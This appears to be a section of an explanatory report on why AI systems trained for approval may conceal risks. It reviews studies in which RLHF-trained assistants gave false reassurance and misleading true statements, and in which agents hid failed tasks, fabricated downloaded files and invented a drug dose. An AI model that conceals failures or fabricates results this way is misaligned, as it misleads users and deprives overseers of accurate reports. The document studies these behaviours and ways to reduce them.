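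An AI proposer may have even less reason to share information than the chief executive in Adams and Ferreira's model, who gets useful advice from the board by disclosing. A system rewarded only for approval gains nothing from advice unless evaluators can return a plan with suggestions and approve the improved version. Drexler's model allows such revisions. The comparison with the chief executive has limits, since Adams and Ferreira's result is theoretical and concerns people who want to keep control of their companies.

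Friendly evaluators aren't an obvious solution for risky plans either. In the worked example with no penalty, an evaluator who approved plans with disclosed risks 70% of the time would cut the threshold from 37.5% to 12.5%. One who approved them 80% of the time would remove the incentive to omit risks, but disclosure would then have no effect on the decision. The hospital might still use the disclosure to prepare paper records for the wards, but it would no longer help the manager turn down a bad plan.

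Evaluators can be strict about risk, approving few plans whose disclosures describe serious dangers, but this makes disclosure less rewarding. They can also make omission less rewarding by being strict about concealment, which means searching for missing risks, treating vague statements as bad news and penalising omissions. Evaluators who want both safe plans and honest disclosures need both kinds of strictness. If they become stricter only about risk, they may get proposals that look better for plans that are just as dangerous.

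*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) considers several parties who supply information to a decision-maker. It finds that, under some conditions, if concealing information is costly, each party reveals more when the others reveal more, but if disclosing it is costly, each reveals less. In the latter case, an additional source of information can leave the decision-maker worse off. An evaluator who punishes a stated risk more than it deserves imposes something like a disclosure cost, so adding independent critics might lead the proposer to leave more of the risk-finding to them.

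Rewarding the disclosure separately from the plan can keep the two kinds of strictness apart. Suppose the strict evaluators in the example still approve only 20% of plans with disclosed risks, but the proposer earns 0.3 points for an accurate disclosure whether or not they approve the plan. Disclosure is then worth 0.5 points again, and the thresholds return to 37.5% and 16.7%. The evaluators would have to reserve the bonus for risks that matter, or the proposer could earn it by disclosing trivial ones, such as slow printers and forgotten passwords.

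## Studies of disclosure when approval is at stake

A direct test of these incentives would train a model to write plans, reward it whenever an evaluator approved one, and compare the risks it disclosed with the real ones. The closest experiments use shopping assistants. The assistant knows whether a product has the feature a customer wants, but the customer doesn't, so the assistant can either tell the customer a disappointing truth or offer false reassurance.

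### Claims about good, bad and unknown features

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, compared what such an assistant claimed before and after RLHF. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of statements made without regard to whether they are true. Each of the 1,200 scenarios offered three products, such as televisions, with a price and eight other features. The assistant had information about the features, but the customer could see only the price.

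In each scenario, the researchers made three versions of the cheapest product. The feature the customer had asked about was good, bad, or missing from the assistant's information. They chose the cheapest product because customers would be happiest to find the feature there, so an honest "no" would be especially unwelcome. A language model classified each reply by what it claimed about the feature. The researchers knew the truth because they had set the features themselves. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B before and after training.

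| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature was good | Left it uncertain | Claimed the feature was bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature is good | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| Feature is unknown | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Feature is bad | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

Training made the assistant slightly better at confirming good features. But it then admitted a bad feature in only 26% of cases, down from 62%, and usually no longer admitted when it didn't know. The three versions were equally common, so these rates show how far a customer could trust the assistant's praise. Before training, the assistant knew the feature was good in 73% of the cases where it said so. After training this fell to 39%, not much better than the 33% it would have reached by praising every product.

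Liang and colleagues conclude that training increases deception substantially more when the assistant doesn't know the truth. The difference is statistically significant but not very large. Unfounded claims rose by 64 percentage points for unknown features and by 56 for bad ones. Proportionally, they rose more for bad features, to nearly six times the original rate, compared with four times for unknown features.

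The evaluator's lack of information probably explains much of the change. The models came from an earlier paper by the same group, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and provided the "human" feedback. It rated conversations before learning whether the product had the feature. This corresponds to setting k to zero in the omission example, so that evaluators never catch the proposer. The assistant could lose a good rating by admitting that the product lacked the feature, but not by falsely claiming that it had it.

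### Whether the assistant still tracked the truth

Liang and colleagues also asked the model directly about the features, in the form of multiple-choice questions, and treated the probability it gave as its belief. They combined beliefs and claims in what they call the Bullshit Index:

index = 1 − |correlation between the model's belief and its claim|

A model whose claims were unrelated to its beliefs would score 1 on the index. Training raised the index by 0.285, while the model's beliefs seemed to stay accurate. Liang and colleagues therefore argue that training mainly made the model stop reporting the truth, rather than confusing it about what was true. The prosecutors that Wei and colleagues trained, by contrast, seemed to get worse at recognising their own fabrications.

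However, the index can rise even when claims still follow beliefs. Suppose a model's beliefs are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and it calls a feature good whenever its belief is above a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 50%, the index is 0.13. With a threshold of 10%, it is 0.48, although the claims still depend entirely on the beliefs. The reported rise could therefore mean that the model needed less evidence to call a feature good, not that its claims had stopped following its beliefs. The table partly supports this reading, since the trained assistant still claimed that a feature was good more often when it was. Customers would be misled either way, but with a low threshold the claims would still carry some information about the feature.

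The classification of claims had no separate category for omission. Liang and colleagues covered omission in another part of the study, where an AI judge looked for four kinds of misleading language. One was "paltering", which means saying something true in order to mislead. In one of their examples, an assistant praises an investment fund's strong past returns and omits its high risk, much like the hospital proposal that covers costs and staffing but not a failed transfer.

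They report that paltering became 57.8% more frequent in the shopping task after training. On a scale where the worst purchase scores −1 and the best scores 1, paltering was associated with a customer result 0.49 points lower before training and 0.89 points lower afterwards, after adjustment for the other three kinds. Unverified claims were associated with a result 0.53 points lower after training. These are correlations, but they suggest that selectively true statements can harm customers at least as much as unsupported ones.

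The counts of paltering are less reliable than the table of claims, because people disagree about what counts as misleading. When Liang and colleagues had people judge the same texts, agreement among them was between 0.03 and 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The AI judge matched the majority verdict 70% to 90% of the time. The increase was also much smaller, about 8% for paltering, in a broader test of 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of assistant.

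In that broader test, some models became more misleading without any training when Liang and colleagues told them to serve both a user who wanted honest advice and an institution with its own commercial interests. Unverified claims rose by about 26% for both GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the other three kinds of misleading language also became more common. An AI system that writes proposals for a supplier would be in a similar position.

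### Ratings given after the outcome

If evaluators reward false reassurance because they don't yet know how things will turn out, it may help to ask them later. Liang and colleagues tested this in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation). The customer talks to the assistant and decides whether to buy. A second model then simulates what happens next, and the evaluator judges the conversation only after that simulation.

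The customer's utility measures their real result. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible purchase scores 1. If a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three on offer has it, buying any of them scores −1, so the customer does better to buy nothing.

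| Assistant's reply | Customer's decision | Utility the customer expects | Utility the customer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of them has 8K | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The cheapest one has 8K (false) | Buys the cheapest | 1 | −1 |

An immediate rating follows the third column and favours the lie, while a rating in hindsight follows the fourth and favours the truth. The assistant can change what the customer expects, but it can't change the simulated outcome of a given purchase, because the conversation isn't part of the simulator's input. Liang and colleagues argue that this protection holds even if the simulator is the assistant's own model and makes mistakes, because the assistant would have no incentive to introduce them.

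When the assistant was trained on immediate ratings, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose steadily while their utility fell below zero. When it was trained on ratings given with hindsight, both rose. The hindsight was only partial, since in the corresponding test with people, buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, while those who bought nothing learned nothing more. Such feedback penalizes an assistant for recommending a bad product but not for talking someone out of a good one.

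For that test, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people to shop with an assistant trained in one of the two ways. Participants rated the assistant from 1 to 5, learned the outcome if they had bought something, and rated it again. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
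| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome, participants couldn't tell the two assistants apart. With about 100 people in each group, a difference of 0.05 points could easily be due to chance. Yet one assistant left its customers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. This is the best evidence that real people, too, may approve of advice that misinforms them. However, the researchers assigned the participants' shopping requirements, and people spending their own money might have asked more questions.

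The human test did not include the original model, so it shows that hindsight training was better than immediate ratings, but not that immediate ratings made the assistant worse for real people. The evidence for that decline comes only from simulated customers. On TrustLLM, a general test of trustworthiness, the average score for avoiding hallucination was 0.44 for the original model, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after hindsight training. The benefit of hindsight training seems to carry over to other tasks more clearly than the damage from immediate ratings does.

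Hindsight works well in the shop because one look at the product shows whether it has the feature. For a rare failure like the hospital's, evaluators would need to see the results of many simulated runs. The simulation would also need to include the danger. If the simulator were the proposer's own model, a risk the model missed would be absent from both the proposal and the simulation. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a simulator may not be enough for complex, multi-stage processes.

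### Failures that agents leave out of their reports

In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI systems disclose what has already gone wrong, which is reasonable to check before asking whether they disclose what might go wrong. They gave 11 models 200 tasks, without training the models. They made the tasks impossible to complete as requested by breaking or removing the tools, or by asking for files that didn't contain the answer or didn't exist. GPT-5 then checked whether the final report admitted the problem.

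Their definition resembles Lang and colleagues' comparison of apparent and true value. A function Φ returns 1 if a task looks successful and 0 if it doesn't, and "upward deception" occurs when

Φ(final report, goal) > Φ(record of what the agent did, goal)

The user sees only the report. The definition doesn't require the agent to intend anything, and an agent that makes up a result but labels it as made up counts as honest.

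| Problem | What counted as concealment | Average of 11 models | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file is broken | Answering without reporting the problem | 62.5% | 27.5%, 97.5% |
| The file doesn't contain the answer | Answering without reporting the problem | 76.4% | 55.0%, 90.0% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | Using the other file without saying so | 53.6% | 2.5%, 90.0% |
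| There is no tool for downloading the file | Not reporting the failed download | 72.1% | 30.0%, 97.5% |
| The file to download doesn't exist | Not reporting the failed download | 60.7% | 0%, 82.5% |

In the last task, agents also wrote a file of their own and passed it off as the download in 45% of cases. GPT-5 was the only agent that never concealed the failure there, which Guo and colleagues attribute to OpenAI's specific training against deception. But in a very similar situation, where the file existed and only the tool was missing, GPT-5 failed to report the missing download in 72.5% of cases. GPT-5 was also the judge, which is another reason to be cautious about its own scores.

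Some agents had clear evidence of the failure. One searched a file for the dose of Xarelto, a drug that prevents blood clots, and its log recorded "Dose found: None". The agent then reported a specific dose with a plausible explanation. Failure to notice seems a less likely explanation here than in the courtroom fabrications, although a line in a log doesn't prove that the model took account of it when writing the report.

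Concealment depended heavily on the instructions. Many tasks required a fixed answer format, such as a choice from a list, which left no obvious place to report a problem. When Guo and colleagues removed that requirement, concealment fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for a DeepSeek model, from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5 and from 95.0% to 72.5% for Kimi K2. A hospital that wants to hear about risks should therefore at least give proposers a place to state them, because even a proposer with no reason to hide risks would report few on a form with room only for costs and dates.

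Telling the agents not to guess and to report problems also helped. In the file-reading tasks, concealment fell from 64% to 25% for the DeepSeek model, from 78% to 30% for GLM-4.5 and from 83% to 50% for Kimi K2. The paper's abstract calls these "only limited reductions", which understates them, although a system that conceals a quarter of its failures is still unreliable. These models weren't being trained on a reward during the tests, whereas in Wei and colleagues' experiment, training soon overrode the instructions to be honest.

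Guo and colleagues did not compare models before and after training, so they can't show that approval caused the concealment. They suggest that developers train models to give answers that look complete and helpful, and that a short error message is too weak a signal to override this habit. Williams and colleagues' booking agent is better evidence of a causal link, since it learned to hide failed bookings while being trained on user ratings. All 11 models in Guo and colleagues' study date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may be quite different for newer ones.

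### How people interpret silence

Whether concealing risks helps win approval also depends on how evaluators react when a proposal mentions none. In theory they should assume the worst, so silence should give no advantage. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* with a simple game in which a sender could disclose private information or withhold it, and a receiver had to respond. The researchers could compare each response with what the sender had withheld, and they asked both players what they believed.

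Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders who expected receivers to react mildly to silence withheld more, and their expectations were accurate on average.

Feedback could make people more sceptical, as Grossman's example of boxes of apples illustrates. Suppose buyers assume that a box holds 40 apples if the seller doesn't say how many. Sellers with fewer than 40 then stay silent, and if every number is equally likely, their boxes hold about 20 on average. Buyers who never open a box keep paying for 40, but those who count the apples after each purchase learn to pay for 20. Now only sellers with fewer than 20 stay silent, so the average falls to 10. As this repeats, the buyers who count soon learn to pay almost nothing when a seller is silent.

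An annotator who rates proposals without learning how they turned out is like a buyer who never sees what they bought. Outcomes reveal rare risks only slowly, so evaluators would learn faster if they were shown the known risks that past proposals left out. Designers of a training process could do this with plans whose risks they had set themselves.

### Forecast and actual costs of approved projects

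Outside the laboratory, sponsors of large public projects have long written plans for others to approve. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002) compared the forecast and actual construction costs of 258 transport projects, worth $90 billion, that legislators, administrators or voters had approved. The forecast was the estimate available at the decision to build, and the actual cost was the one in the accounts at completion, with inflation removed. Unlike a small risk of failure, a project's actual cost becomes known every time a project is finished.

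Actual costs exceeded the forecast in 86% of projects and were 28% higher on average. The average overrun was 44.7% for railways, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4% for roads. Flyvbjerg and colleagues acknowledge the common objections that early estimates are necessarily rough and that projects change. Los Angeles, for example, added safer crossings, better pavements and new fences to a light rail line after the first plans.

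They answer the first objection by arguing that rough estimates should be too high about as often as they are too low, and these estimates clearly weren't. They answer the second by citing research showing that promoters routinely leave out costs and risks they will have to face later, such as safety measures or difficult ground. Decision-makers who approve a project on an incomplete estimate are misinformed whatever the reason for the omission, but the omission doesn't prove that anyone knew the true cost and hid it.

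The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim than its main text. The abstract says that error can't explain the underestimates and that the best explanation is "strategic misrepresentation, i.e., lying". The main text does not claim final proof that lying is the main cause, and says such proof would require interviewing or surveying many forecasters about their reasons. The strongest direct evidence of lying that the paper cites comes from an earlier study of a small number of urban railways.

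Selection could also produce a one-sided error without any lying or optimism. Suppose two projects will each cost 100, and honest forecasters independently estimate each at either 80 or 120 with equal probability. A government builds the one with the lower estimate, or either one if the estimates are equal. There is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is 80, so three quarters of approved projects will cost 25% more than forecast, and the rest will cost 17% less. The average overrun is about 15%, even though the estimates were unbiased before selection.

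It's hard to say how much of the real gap this explains, because a sample of completed projects leaves out the proposals that lost. Comparing roads with railways doesn't settle the question either. Flyvbjerg and colleagues speculate that roads have smaller overruns because formulas often determine their funding, whereas railways more often have to win votes. Stronger competition would encourage strategic underestimates, but it would also make accidental ones more likely to be selected. Railways may also be harder to estimate.

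Other researchers have attacked the explanation more fiercely. According to TransportXtra's *Academics clash over causes of transport project cost rises*, Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui called Flyvbjerg's work "akin to being fake news" and said no evidence supported delusion and deception as the main causes. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and Budzier (2018) replied in *Five things you should know about cost overrun*, criticizing the pair's methods and warning against inconsistent baselines, removing outliers and using invalid data from consultancies. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) then argued in *On de-bunking 'fake news' in a post truth era* that the evidence for the planning fallacy, people's tendency to be too optimistic about their own plans, rests on flawed methods.

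The cause matters less for training AI systems than for judging a human forecaster. Suppose a model's risk estimates are honest but noisy, so it sometimes puts the hospital's one in fifty risk at one in thirty and sometimes at one in a hundred. If evaluators can't check the estimates and approve low ones more often, training makes low ones more common. The model would end up understating risks even if it started unbiased and no developer ever deliberately rewarded a lie.
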